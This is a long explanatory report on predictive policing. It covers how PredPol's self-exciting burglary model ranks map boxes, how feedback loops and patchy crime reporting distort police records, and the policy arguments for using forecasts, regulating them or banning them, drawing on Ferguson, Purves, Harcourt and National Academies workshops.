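# Predictive crime models in policing: their assumptions and who answers for them

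## How a crime forecast directs police patrols

Predictive policing uses statistical models to forecast crime so that police can decide where to send officers or whom to watch. The models use police records of the dates, types and addresses of past incidents, and sometimes files on people the police already know. Police departments in the United States began using the method around 2011, mostly to plan patrols against burglary and car theft, and some of its best-known users have since stopped. The British government is funding a crime map of England and Wales that it wants in operation by 2030.

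A *place-based forecast* predicts where and when crime is likely, usually for small map squares and one police shift. A *person-based forecast* scores how likely a named person is to offend or become a victim. Police plan patrols mainly from place-based forecasts, though these can also draw on information about people. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared a forecasting model with human crime analysts in Los Angeles and in the English county of Kent. The Kent analyst chose places to patrol largely by where prolific offenders and their associates lived and worked.

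Place-based forecasting grew out of *hot-spot policing*, which means concentrating patrols on places with much recorded crime, with or without a predictive model. *Recorded crime* means the incidents entered in police data, not all crime that occurs. Analysts can find hot spots just by counting these incidents. In a Philadelphia foot-patrol experiment described by Mohler and colleagues, researchers ranked places by their crime over three years, giving the latest year full weight, the year before it half and the earliest a quarter, and then kept the same hot spots throughout. A British data project does something similar for a whole country. Safer Streets' *Scaling up* (2025) divides the map into hexagons about 350 metres high, counts crimes over the past one, three and twelve months, and ranks each hexagon by how often it reaches the top 0.1% over a three-year period.

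A predictive model adds a new ranking each day that gives more weight to recent crimes, which is a difference of degree. The US National Academies concluded in 2018, in a passage that Taylor and Ratcliffe quote, that the two approaches were still hard to tell apart.

### From a break-in to a police record

Mohler and colleagues began their trial in November 2011 in Foothill, a Los Angeles police division. When a resident there reports a burglary, an officer takes the details, and the burglary goes into the records management system, the department's incident database.

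This burglary is a *reported incident*, a recorded crime that a victim or witness brought to the police. If a passing patrol had caught the burglar at the window, it would have been a *discovered incident*, one that officers found themselves. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, separate the two because officers can discover crimes only where they are present, whereas residents can report them from any street.

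Suppose that two streets have the same amount of crime, and that residents of each report four incidents a month. Police regularly patrol one of the streets and discover two more incidents there. The records now show six crimes on that street and four on the other, a difference due entirely to the patrol. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a research organisation, describes the general result that heavily patrolled places are over-represented in police data. The size of the effect depends on the offence. Burglary victims have reason to call the police, if only to claim insurance, whereas a drug sale has no victim at the scene who is likely to report it.

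The Los Angeles system sent the model only the date, time, type and address of each crime. These data did not show whether a resident had reported the crime or an officer had discovered it. Ensign and colleagues therefore describe the output as a forecast of where incidents will be reported or discovered, not where crime will happen.

### The self-exciting model

The trial used the model behind PredPol, software that a California company of the same name sold to police departments. It is a *self-exciting model*, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby. The mathematics comes from seismology, where it is used to model the aftershocks that follow an earthquake. The case for applying it to crime is that burglaries cluster in time and space, so a recent break-in makes another one nearby more likely, a pattern criminologists call near-repeat victimisation.

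The model divides a city into *boxes*, map squares that it can mark for patrol. For each box it gives a rate:

> predicted rate = μ + Σ θω · exp(−ω × days since the crime)

The sign Σ means that the term after it is added up over all past crimes in the box. The other symbols are:

- μ, the background rate, is the number of crimes a day to expect in the box from its lasting conditions. Mohler and colleagues estimate it from the box's own crimes over the past 365 days, without census data or a list of bars and car parks.
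- θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off.
- ω governs how fast that extra risk fades.

In a hypothetical box, the background rate is 0.02 burglaries a day, or one every fifty days, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. Burglars struck there two days ago and ten days ago. Each burglary added θω, or 0.03, to the daily rate when it happened, and that addition decays over time. The more recent burglary still contributes 0.03 × exp(−0.2), about 0.025, and the earlier one contributes 0.03 × exp(−1), about 0.011. With the background rate, the total is about 0.056 burglaries a day, nearly three times the background rate. If no more burglaries happen, the extra risk halves about every seven days.

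Even at the raised rate, the box would average only one burglary every eighteen days. The number is much more useful for comparing one box with another than for predicting a burglary tonight.

Nobody observes whether one burglary set off another, so the computer estimates μ, θ and ω from the pattern of past crimes, using a procedure called expectation-maximisation. It starts with a guess at the three values and calculates, for each crime, the probability that the crime belonged to the background and the probability that each earlier crime in the box triggered it. For a burglary today in the invented box, these probabilities would be 36% for the background, 44% for the burglary two days ago and 20% for the older one. The computer then recalculates the three values from the probabilities for all crimes in all boxes, and repeats both steps until the values settle.

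As long as θ is below one, each chain of aftershocks dies out. At θ = 0.3, a burglary leads directly to an average of 0.3 others, and to about 0.43 when all later crimes in the chain are included. Police can also end a chain by stepping in. Mohler and colleagues mention this but state that the model does not account for it.

### From a ranked list to a patrol, and back

During the trial, software on the police server sent new crime reports every hour to the forecasting system, which converted each address into a point on the map. At four every morning, the system re-estimated the model using data from the previous 365 days and ranked all the boxes, each 150 by 150 metres (roughly 500 by 500 feet). The map for each shift marked the twenty highest-ranked boxes in a division, so the number of marked boxes was the same on quiet nights as on bad ones.

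The researchers chose several of these settings by judgement. They matched the box size to a city block in Foothill and kept it for the other divisions, because officers find many tiny areas harder to patrol than a few larger ones. They describe the choice of a year's data as subjective, though in line with earlier hot-spot studies. At any one time, the marked boxes covered 0.38% of Foothill's area and 1.32% of the much smaller Southwest division.

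Commanders printed the map, with a list of the nearest cross streets, and handed it out at roll call. Officers were to "get in the box" when they had time. The department did not prescribe what they did there. Some teams preferred to enforce laws against minor offences, others to pursue known offenders or talk with residents. Officers logged their arrival and departure on the terminal in the car, which gave the researchers a measure of patrol time.

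The model's list of boxes changed little from day to day. In Southwest division, 97% of the boxes on a given day appeared again the next day, and 62% were still there after thirty days. The human analyst, who tended to follow the latest crimes, repeated only 27% from one day to the next. The model's stability suggests that the background rate, built up over a year, largely determined which boxes ranked highest. This is also one reason the method is hard to tell from ordinary hot-spot policing.

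Suppose the box with the forced window makes the list and a patrol car spends half an hour there. A burglar may see the car and leave, so the records will contain one fewer crime. Or the officers may find a stolen car that nobody had yet missed, which adds a crime to the records. The next morning's forecast uses these altered records. Because the formula has no term for patrols, it lowers the box's score after a deterred burglary as if the underlying danger had passed, and raises it after a discovery as if crime had grown.

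In this *feedback loop*, forecasts move patrols, patrols change the records, and the records change the next forecasts. It can turn into *runaway feedback*, which drives patrols towards one area out of proportion to its crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified model. The effect of patrols on the forecasts depends heavily on which offences are counted. The Los Angeles forecasts used only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, so a drug arrest inside a box would not have raised that box's score. If a department had fed drug offences into the same formula, its officers' own discoveries would have influenced the forecasts far more.

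### What the forecast takes for granted

In *Algorithmic prediction in policing* (2018), the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses and the criminologist Janet Chan set out the assumptions on which such software depends. The abstract lists four: accuracy, continuity, the irrelevance of omitted variables, and the primary importance of certain information, such as location. It adds that the software directs police towards particular responses and away from others, which amounts to a further assumption about what a forecast is for. The table applies each assumption to the burglary forecast.

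| Assumption | Applied to burglary | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Police records show where burglaries happen. | People on some streets report a smaller share of their burglaries than people on others. |
| Continuity | Coming burglaries will follow the pattern of the past year. | Burglars change their targets faster than a year of data can reflect. |
| Irrelevance of omitted variables | Nothing outside the records would alter the ranking. | An event missing from the data, such as a prolific burglar's release from prison, shifts the risk from one box to another. |
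| Primary importance of location | The place of past burglaries is the best guide to future ones. | Burglary depends more on who is offending than on where earlier offences took place. |
| Direction towards certain responses | A patrol is the right answer to a high score. | Better locks or street lighting would prevent more burglaries than a patrol car. |

A model can partly account for some factors it has no data on, such as street lighting. If a dark alley attracts burglars year after year, those burglaries raise the background rate the model estimates for the alley. The forecast becomes less reliable when an omitted factor changes, because the records then describe conditions that no longer hold.

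Continuity holds better for some crimes than for others. Bennett Moses and Chan (2014), in *Using Big Data for Legal and Law Enforcement Decisions*, point out that machine learning yields useful inferences only where there is some regularity to model. They add that people decide which data to include, how to clean them and what counts as a successful test, so what to treat as regular is partly a human choice. In an interview for UNSW's *Predictive policing*, Bennett Moses says a useful model is possible for a crime like burglary, since its rates differ between areas and follow patterns. She says prediction works very badly for crimes such as kidnapping and domestic violence. For domestic violence, the problem is accuracy, because so much of it is never reported to the police.

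Modellers have examined the assumption about responses less than people who study police work have. Nancy La Vigne, then head of the research arm of the US Justice Department, argued at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) that the field needs better guidance on what officers should do at a predicted hot spot. Without it, she warned, they may simply enforce more, which would harm public trust and safety. She also expected police to keep using data to allocate patrols even if they abandoned predictive algorithms. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) records a related difficulty that the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh raised, the "handoff problem", in which officers and agencies may act in quite different ways on a prediction once software has produced it.

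The PredPol formula also assumes that patrols do not affect the records. This assumption is closely related to the records' accuracy but separate from it. Records could be a fair measure of crime when a department installs the software, then become a worse one as the forecasts begin to determine where officers spend their time.

### Adoption since 2011 and use in late 2026

The idea that algorithms could predict crime hot spots arose around 2009, according to the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson, whose account appears in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). Supporters presented it as an objective way to manage officers and budgets and as an answer to complaints about racial injustice in policing. Santa Cruz, California, was an early adopter in 2011, making daily forecasts from about eight years of car and home burglary data. Los Angeles began its trial the same year.

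*Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* recounts that the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in the spring of 2020, after years of local resistance and national criticism. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June. By then PredPol was the best-known name in the field, which hurt the company. It renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, took on its engineers and parts of its business. SoundThinking had already acquired a rival forecasting product, HunchLab, in 2018.

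Forecasting in the United States has moved towards larger packages of police software, where outsiders can less easily see it. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, told the National Academies workshop that AI forecasts of where crime will happen could become an integral part of such software. Joh expects private companies to sell platforms that combine prediction with video analysis, number-plate readers, gunshot detection and social media monitoring. A department that buys one of these platforms may never separately decide to adopt predictive policing.

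Federal agencies have also applied prediction to drivers. According to a report by the news site 404 Media, carried on Techdirt's *Predictive policing* page in September 2026, Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. This is much closer to a person-based forecast than to a map of burglary risk. Elsewhere, maps remain the usual form. *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (Ali, 2026) describes a system that the Dubai force demonstrated in November.

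Britain's main project is a publicly funded crime map of England and Wales. The UK government put an initial £4 million into it in August 2025, with prototypes due by April 2026 and full operation by 2030. The news site DIGIT reported that the map would draw on data shared between police, councils and social services, including criminal records, the locations of earlier incidents and the behavioural patterns of known offenders. If the finished system uses those behavioural patterns, a street's high score could reflect who lives there as much as the crimes committed there.

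Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026), the programme's next announcement after the prototypes' deadline, does not report what the prototypes delivered or how well they performed. Dated 14 April, it says that a second phase "will develop" the national map. The £50 million from UKRI, Britain's largest public funder of research, covers five programmes, including the map. The map is meant to show, street by street, clusters of anti-social behaviour, theft, crime against shops, knife crime, and violence against women and girls. By that description, it would find hot spots rather than forecast crimes for a coming shift. Local pilots will use it to try to cut the crimes they target by 30%, starting with knife crime.

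The Home Office has also announced a national centre for AI in policing, Police.AI, as part of the police reforms it published in January 2026. The centre is meant to test AI tools and help forces across England and Wales adopt them.

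## Three positions: use forecasts, use them under conditions, or ban them

Britain is building a national crime map, while several American cities have given up forecasting. There are roughly three positions on what police should do. Developers, many police leaders and some policy analysts want police to use forecasts. Many legal scholars, philosophers and criminologists would allow them if police first met certain conditions. Civil rights groups and community organisers have campaigned for a ban.

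These positions overlap. Some supporters of forecasting also ask for safeguards, and some opponents have published rules for departments that use forecasts anyway. Much of the research used to argue for a ban comes from scholars who ask only for stricter rules.

### The case for using forecasts

Crime clusters in a few places. Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (2018), state that a few percent of a city's land may hold 25–50% of its crime. If 4% of a city has 40% of the crime, a square kilometre there has sixteen times as much crime as one elsewhere, yet a patrol car driving at random would spend only 4% of its time there.

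In July 2026 the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, published *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. It says that a small share of people account for much of the crime, and concludes that data can help police anticipate harm and use scarce resources better, provided that they confirm the tools work and pair them with safeguards.

Police departments have limited patrol time. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, a UCLA anthropologist who co-founded PredPol, describes the aim of forecasting as reducing uncertainty so that police can send officers where they are most likely to disrupt crime. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018), he advises departments to match the number of forecast boxes to the number of patrol cars they have. A division with three cars might be able to cover three to six boxes.

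Supporters expect these patrols to work mainly by preventing crime, not through arrests. The usual explanation, which *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) takes from research on hot-spot policing, is that a visible officer removes the opportunity for crime without having to stop anyone, and that the effect lasts for some time after the officer leaves. Sean Malinowski of the Los Angeles police gave a similar account, quoted in *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. The department kept arrests out of its model because some residents feared a self-fulfilling prophecy. It hoped to send officers where crimes had happened and so deny offenders the chance to commit more.

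**Victims' reports.** Supporters also regard victims' reports as better evidence than an officer's hunch. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, makes this argument in *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation of the company by the American news site The Markup. He says people are likely to call the police after a burglary or a car theft, so the data come from the victims themselves. However, many victims never call. Brantingham and colleagues accept that a feedback loop might arise even with such data, which would draw patrols towards places where residents were asking for help.

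Brantingham also questions the assumption that prejudice in the records must lead to too much policing. Police can learn of a burglary in four ways: a resident reports it, an officer notices a forced door, an officer catches the burglar, or a search during a traffic stop turns up stolen goods. In the first two cases the officer deals with a victim. An officer prejudiced against that victim may record the burglary as a trespass or discourage the victim from filing a report, which makes the street look safer than it is. In the other two cases the officer deals with a suspect, and the same prejudice leads the officer to record a more serious crime than the one that occurred. If most of a model's data come from victims, prejudice could leave a minority neighbourhood with too few patrols.

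Supporters are wary of correcting forecasts for race for the same reason. Mohler, Raje and colleagues tested an adjustment that pushes a model towards giving each racial group the same amount of patrol per head. They warn that if residents of minority neighbourhoods do suffer more crime, the adjustment will take protection away from them. MacDonald gave this as his reason for not adopting it. But the researchers also write that where biased arrests have inflated the crime figures, the adjustment could remove the bias while keeping the forecasts far better than chance.

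Police have to send their cars somewhere, so a fair test compares forecasts with whatever would replace them, such as officers' own discretion. Elizabeth Joh made this point at the National Academies workshop, noting that policing has always depended heavily on individual judgement. Officers seldom record why they turn down one street rather than another, whereas a formula is written down and anyone who has it can rerun it on different data. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe argues that administrators and voters can therefore make an informed decision about a model and its inputs, which they cannot do with an analyst's instincts.

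Two outside statisticians, Kristian Lum and William Isaac, checked PredPol's formula by simulating its use on drug crime in Oakland. They write in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* that they could do so only because researchers linked to the company had published the algorithm. Many vendors keep their algorithms secret and control who may evaluate them. A secret formula is no better than a secretive officer, and may be worse, since a commander can at least ask a human analyst to justify a decision.

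PredPol's founders and their co-author Matthew Valasik end their 2018 paper by asking whether police would be negligent if they had information that led to accurate forecasts and "failed to act on it for fear of potential bias". The question leaves critics having to justify burglaries that a patrol might have prevented. MacDonald made a similar charge against the more than 1,400 mathematicians who signed a 2020 letter urging colleagues not to work with police. He called it irresponsible for a whole profession to refuse to help protect vulnerable communities.

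Much of this argument depends on the forecast being accurate. Ignoring a forecast is negligent only if the forecast is right, a patrol would prevent the crime, and the patrol would not do more harm than the crime. The charge is also weaker if a cheaper method works nearly as well. For example, a commander who sends cars to the streets that had the most burglaries last year is responding to the risk without buying software.

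Supporters complain that critics skip the question of whether forecasts work. In *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, the journalist Jesse Singal says reporters who attacked PredPol made no effort to evaluate the algorithm's effectiveness. The Markup, which examined who lived in the places the software marked, does state that it did not try to measure the accuracy of PredPol's predictions.

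British police leaders have argued more for focusing on hot spots in general than for any particular software. In February 2025 the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces, defended the use of data as a way to make the most of limited resources. It said the public would expect police to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime.

### The case for using them under conditions

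Andrew Ferguson's *Policing Predictive Policing* (2017) set out one of the earliest detailed frameworks for vetting these systems. It lists nine issues that police should settle before adopting any predictive technology: data, methodology, social science, transparency, accountability, practical implementation, administration, vision and security. Under data, Ferguson covers human error and fragmented or biased records. Under methodology, he asks whether a model is sound on its own terms, whether its results carry over to other settings, and how often it is wrong.

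The heading on social science reflects the worry that a department could have good grounds for forecasting burglary and almost none for forecasting violence with the same software. Researchers had studied the patterns of burglary and car theft closely before anyone sold forecasts of them. Police then extended the method to shootings, and later to named people, without an equivalent body of research.

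By the time of the National Academies workshop, Ferguson's conditions had become more specific. He would exclude from the data any crimes that police discover themselves, along with disorder and other minor "quality-of-life" offences. Developers would have to address the feedback loop directly. Elected representatives would approve a system before police used it, under policies written in advance, and audits would give residents a say. Police could use a high-risk forecast to decide which streets to patrol, but could not count it towards the suspicion they need to stop someone.

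**Testing and regulation.** Several speakers at the workshop wanted an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medicines before companies may sell them. Joh pointed out that police technology can also harm people, yet no one has to weigh the harms against the benefits before officers start using it. Jens Ludwig of the University of Chicago thought dismissing data-driven policing altogether would be a lost opportunity, given what data have done for medicine and education. He wanted the proposed agency to consider regular measures of how residents feel about the police in addition to crime figures.

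A strict approval process would delay effective tools along with ineffective ones. Philip Lukens, a former police chief, asked the workshop to weigh the demand for validation against the urgency of a threat. The criminologist David Weisburd said that small police agencies may lack the knowledge to question a vendor about its product. Requiring each department to check its own software could therefore achieve little, which is one reason to give the task to a national body.

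Approval before use would not catch problems that appear later. According to the National Academies, the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles asked buyers at the same workshop to insist on outside audits and continuing access for researchers and journalists working on their own initiative.

The British campaign has focused on legal duties. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a 2026 petition by the civil liberties group Liberty, calls predictive policing algorithms discriminatory but asks the government for binding rules on all police AI. Independent testers would examine each system before police used it on communities and monitor it afterwards. The government would ban any system that proved unsafe or discriminatory. A named person would answer for every AI-assisted decision, and a properly funded regulator would enforce the rules.

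Liberty also wants police to tell anyone affected by such a decision and give them enough information to challenge it. This is simpler for one person's score than for a map, because a patrol box affects everyone who lives in it or walks through it. Police would have to work out whom to notify, and whether the named person should be the commander who handed out the map or the officer who stopped someone.

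Renée Cummings of the University of Virginia told the National Academies workshop that the danger of a forecast depends on what people do about it. The risk is low if the forecast leads the city to install street lights or clean up a park, but high if it leads to harassment or unconstitutional searches. Ferguson went further and said that identifying places or people at risk is not a problem in itself, but that how police have responded is.

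Nancy La Vigne described a project in Newark, New Jersey, in an account recorded by the National Academies. Researchers mapped gun violence with risk-terrain modelling, a method that relates crime to features of a place such as its shops and vacant buildings. The map showed violence around small grocery shops. Residents discussed why and interviewed owners and customers, and the project then put up lighting rather than relying mainly on police patrols. Some violent crimes fell afterwards, though the account does not establish how much of the fall was due to the lights.

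In *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, the philosopher Duncan Purves makes a moral argument for putting conditions on the use of forecasts. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the data are unbiased, the forecasts are accurate and the police act in good faith. Even then, extra patrols lead to more stops, searches and mistaken arrests, some of which fall on innocent people. If most of the areas marked for extra patrols are in Black neighbourhoods, innocent Black residents bear more than their share of the burden of public safety. Purves compares this to racial profiling, which many people consider unfair even where it would catch more offenders.

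An obvious reply is that the same residents gain most when crime falls. The philosopher Mathias Risse and the economist Richard Zeckhauser used this reasoning to defend profiling in principle, arguing that a group has no complaint about an unequal burden if it benefits overall. Purves answers with the philosopher Jonathan Parry's idea about the right to refuse help. In Parry's example, an attacker is sawing through the cable of a lift with a man inside. A passer-by could save the man by shooting the attacker, but the man is a committed pacifist and has refused this help. The passer-by cannot then justify the shooting on the grounds that it would save the man. Similarly, Purves argues, police cannot justify harm to innocent residents by citing benefits to neighbours who have validly refused those benefits.

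A refusal for trivial or bigoted reasons would not count. Purves thinks many Black Americans have good reasons to refuse, including a justified distrust of the police and a duty to protect their children and grandchildren from police violence.

How much this changes depends on how many people refuse. Imagine that patrols bring a neighbourhood 100 units of benefit, spread evenly among its residents, and cause 60 units of harm to innocent people. The patrols are justified if 19% of residents refuse, because 81 units of benefit still count, but not if half refuse, because only 50 do. The 19% comes from a 2020 Gallup poll that Purves cites, in which 19% of Black Americans wanted police to spend less time in their area and 81% wanted the same amount or more. On these figures, most of the benefit would still count under his test. But Gallup asked about police presence in general, and Purves notes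 that no survey had asked people about forecasts.

He advises involving residents in decisions about strategy and choosing remedies other than patrols where they would prevent a similar amount of crime. Charlotte Gill of George Mason University told the National Academies workshop that police should consult residents before buying a system. Neither proposal settles who can consent for a neighbourhood. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, observed at the workshop that a chief often serves several communities, and that they may disagree about forecasting.

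### The case for a ban

Amnesty International UK called for a ban on predictive policing in its February 2025 report *Automated Racism*. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had already campaigned for years against such programmes in Los Angeles. Opponents argue that police records carry past discrimination into the forecasts, that software makes the results look neutral, and that no audit can fix this.

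Lum and Isaac provide much of the reasoning about records, although they ask for transparency rules, not a ban. In The Appeal, they describe police data as a mixture of policing strategy, relations between police and residents, and crime itself. A department that has policed one community too heavily for years will continue to do so if it follows the forecasts. A study quoted in Criminal Legal News' *NYU Study Shows Predictive Policing Systems Promote Bad Data, Bad Policing* finds that the danger is greatest in places with long histories of unlawful policing.

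PredPol answered that its software never used race, which the company said ruled out the civil rights violations seen with other systems. At the workshop, the legal scholar Rashida Richardson rejected this kind of claim, arguing that segregation has tied race to place so closely in the United States that data about location can stand in for data about race. As the National Academies summarise her account, segregation concentrated social problems in poorer, non-white neighbourhoods. Those problems brought more police, who made more of the stops and arrests that go into crime data. Her argument applies even if officers are unprejudiced and every burglary report is accurate, because discrimination in housing would still have helped determine which neighbourhoods had the most burglaries.

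The American Civil Liberties Union has warned that predictive policing may amount to "tech-washing" of existing discriminatory practices. Residents can challenge an officer who says that a neighbourhood is full of criminals, but the same opinion is harder to challenge when a computer presents it as a risk score, because the score appears neutral. Celida Soto Garcia, an anti-hunger campaigner in Birmingham, Alabama, told The Markup that police had always looked down on such areas and "now they have the data to prove it".

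Shakeer Rahman of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition regards "predictive policing" as a branding term more than a technology. He told the National Academies workshop that the association with science brings the police money and makes conduct that would otherwise look troubling seem legitimate. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy group, was concerned about what officers expect when they arrive, and gave the example of a gunshot detector that sends police out ready for gunfire when nobody may have fired a shot. A forecast that marks a street as dangerous could put officers on edge in the same way.

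Supporters of forecasting say that a written model is easier to check than an officer's judgement. Opponents reply that most people never get the chance to check the model, and will trust it because it is a model. Both claims could be true of the same system.

**Audits might not help.** An audit of accuracy usually compares forecasts with later police records. If those records overstate crime in a neighbourhood, a model that overstates it by the same amount will pass. An audit of fairness requires someone to choose a definition of fairness. Redmiles told the National Academies workshop that computer scientists have at least 21 definitions and that no system can satisfy them all at once. Rahman argued that such choices, like any weighing of the benefits and drawbacks of policing, are political and have no objective scientific answer. He thought it was a mistake to leave them to experts.

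Audits could still be useful despite this objection. An auditor could find that a model relied on drug arrests, or that a department had sent patrols to one district for years without result. A city council could choose the definition of fairness, which would make the choice openly political. The objection is stronger against audits that treat fairness as a technical matter for the vendor.

A more sweeping argument is about the police themselves. At the workshop, Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers quoted the researcher Ben Green, who expects police to make discriminatory outcomes worse even with the fairest and most accurate algorithms, unless cities change the core functions and values of the police. If Green is right, neither cleaner data nor better code would help. But his argument applies equally to officers who use a paper map of last year's burglaries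 or no map at all, so a ban on forecasting would leave the cause in place. Rahman accepts this and wants communities to address policing as a whole rather than one technology at a time. According to Purves, the coalition is among the critics who oppose having a police force at all.

Opponents would spend the money on the causes of crime instead. Freddy Martinez of Lucy Parsons Labs, a Chicago group that investigates police technology, told the National Academies workshop that the areas police classify as high-crime are also the ones with lead in the water, poverty and closed schools. "It is always the same map," he said. Rahman named housing and education as better investments. He also doubted that police should deliver services even when a forecast points to a need for them, since people in heavily policed areas may not want help from someone who can arrest them. On this point he disagrees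 with those who would keep the forecasts and change the response.

As long as departments keep using forecasts, some opponents support conditions as a second-best option. Musa's association asks the US Justice Department to consider whether federal agencies should use forecasting tools at all. Failing that, it wants federal funding to depend on strict validation and disclosure.

Forecasts about named people face a further moral objection. Susser, in *Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption*, argues that using them means judging individuals by generalisations and failing to respect them as full ethical persons. Better data would not meet this objection, because the objection is to treating someone as a likely offender before they have done anything. It is much weaker when applied to a map of burglary risk.

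### Harcourt's argument that targeting can raise total crime

In *Against Prediction* (2007), published before PredPol existed, the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that police who concentrate on the group that offends most may increase crime overall, because the people they stop watching may offend more. This argument would hold even if police records were perfect and no officer were prejudiced.

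In an invented example, police divide their attention equally between two groups of 1,000 people each. They then shift much of it to group A, which has more offenders.

| | Offenders before the shift | Offenders after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, now policed more | 100 | 90 |
| Group B, now policed less | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 150 | 160 |

The extra policing deters ten people in group A from crime. In group B, twenty people who had been obeying the law start committing crimes because the risk of arrest is lower. Police looking only at group A would report a success.

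The result depends on how strongly each group responds. Total crime rises whenever more people start offending in group B than stop in group A. Because A began with twice as many offenders, a 10% fall there would cancel out a 20% rise in B, but in the example B rises by 40%. If A had fallen to 70 and B had risen to 60, the total would have dropped to 130, and the same shift would have been good policy.

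Economists call this responsiveness *elasticity*, which here means the percentage change in offending for each 1% change in policing. In the first example, if police had increased their attention to A by half and cut it by half for B, the elasticity would be 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, ignoring the minus signs. Harcourt argues that police seldom know these figures and cannot infer responsiveness from a higher rate of offending. The group that offends more might even be the less responsive one. If people in group A offend more because they have few lawful ways to earn money, a greater risk of arrest may do little to deter them.

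Group B must also notice that police attention has fallen. This is plausible when police openly concentrate their searches on one racial group or withdraw from whole districts. It is less plausible for forecasts like those in the Los Angeles trial. Officers there visited the few marked boxes in spare moments, so each street elsewhere would have lost very little patrol time. Brantingham and colleagues cite research in which patrols also deterred crime in nearby areas. If that happens, offending in some less-patrolled places would fall instead of rising.

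In Harcourt's example nobody moves, and the extra offenders in group B are different people from those whom police deterred in group A. His argument is therefore separate from the familiar worry that a burglar will move to the next street, and it does not depend on the feedback loop either. Harcourt himself favoured random selection in policing over prediction, but his arithmetic alone supports the more limited claim that police should measure crime across a whole city before they conclude that targeting works.

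### Where the positions part

| Question | Use | Use under conditions | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factual:** Do police records show where crime happens? | Well enough, for crimes that victims report | For some offences, once someone has checked the data | No, they also reflect past discrimination |
| **Factual:** Do forecasts help police reduce total crime? | Yes, by putting officers where they deter most | Police should have to show this before adoption | Unproven, and targeting could increase it |
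| **Factual:** Can outsiders find and correct a model's faults? | More easily than an officer's | Yes, with access to the system and a regulator | Not faults that come from policing itself |
| **Moral:** Does less crime justify burdens on innocent residents? | Yes, if their neighbourhood gains overall | Only if enough of them accept it, or the burden is light | Not while policing treats communities unequally |
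| **Moral:** Who should decide whether police use forecasts? | Police leaders, answerable to voters | Elected bodies and residents, advised by independent testers | The communities under most scrutiny, who may refuse |
| **Moral:** What should a high-risk area receive? | Patrols | Whatever suits the cause, including lighting and social services | Housing, schools and health care, not delivered by police |

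## Whether police records measure crime

How well police records show where crime happens depends on the offence, because a crime has to pass three filters before it appears in a police database.

For a crime to enter police records, someone has to report it or an officer has to discover it. The police then have to accept it as a crime, which they may not do if the evidence is weak or the officer doubts the caller. Finally, they classify it, and a burglary forecast uses only the incidents they file as burglaries.

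In a hypothetical example, two districts have 100 burglaries each. Residents report 70 burglaries in district A and 35 in district B, so A appears to have twice as many. The way police handle the reports can widen the gap. If they accept 90% of the reports in A and 80% in B, then misfile three burglaries as trespassing in each district, their records show 60 burglaries in A and 25 in B.

| | District A | District B |
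|---|---|---|
| Burglaries that happen | 100 | 100 |
| Residents report | 70 | 35 |
| Police accept | 63 | 28 |
| Police file as burglary | 60 | 25 |

Under-reporting alone does not distort a ranking. If two districts had the same number of burglaries and residents of each reported 35% of them, police would miss most of the burglaries but could still see that the districts had equal numbers. A model that ranks boxes on a map needs records that capture the same share of crime in every box, even if that share is small.

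### Which crimes reach the police

The public largely determines which crimes the police hear about. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024) cites research in which victims and witnesses made about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene made about 6%. Governments estimate unreported crime by surveying people about crimes they have suffered and asking whether the police were told. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives the latest figures from the US survey.

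| Crime | Share reported to police, 2023 | Share reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Burglary | 42% | 41% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |
| Rape and sexual assault | 46% | 24% |
| Drug possession | No victim to ask | No victim to ask |

The figures for vehicle theft, burglary, simple assault and other theft hardly changed. Those for robbery and rape changed too much in one year to be reliable. The government was testing a new questionnaire in 2024 and gave the old one to about 109,000 people, less than half the usual number. Jeff Asher, in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, thinks the smaller sample is the most likely reason for that year's jump in the reporting of serious violence.

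The survey's estimates also depend on how interviewers ask the questions. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives a rate of 8.9 vehicle thefts per 1,000 households for 2024, based on the new questionnaire. The old questionnaire produced a rate of 6.3 for the same year.

Even so, the survey shows clear differences in how often some crimes are reported. Owners report three-quarters of vehicle thefts nationally, so a district where every vehicle theft was reported would appear to have at most a third more than an average district with the same number. For other theft, it would appear to have four times as many. The Los Angeles forecasts could therefore have mixed good records with poor ones on a single map, because they combined car theft with burglary, most of which is never reported to the police, and with theft from vehicles, which probably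 belongs with the survey's "other theft".

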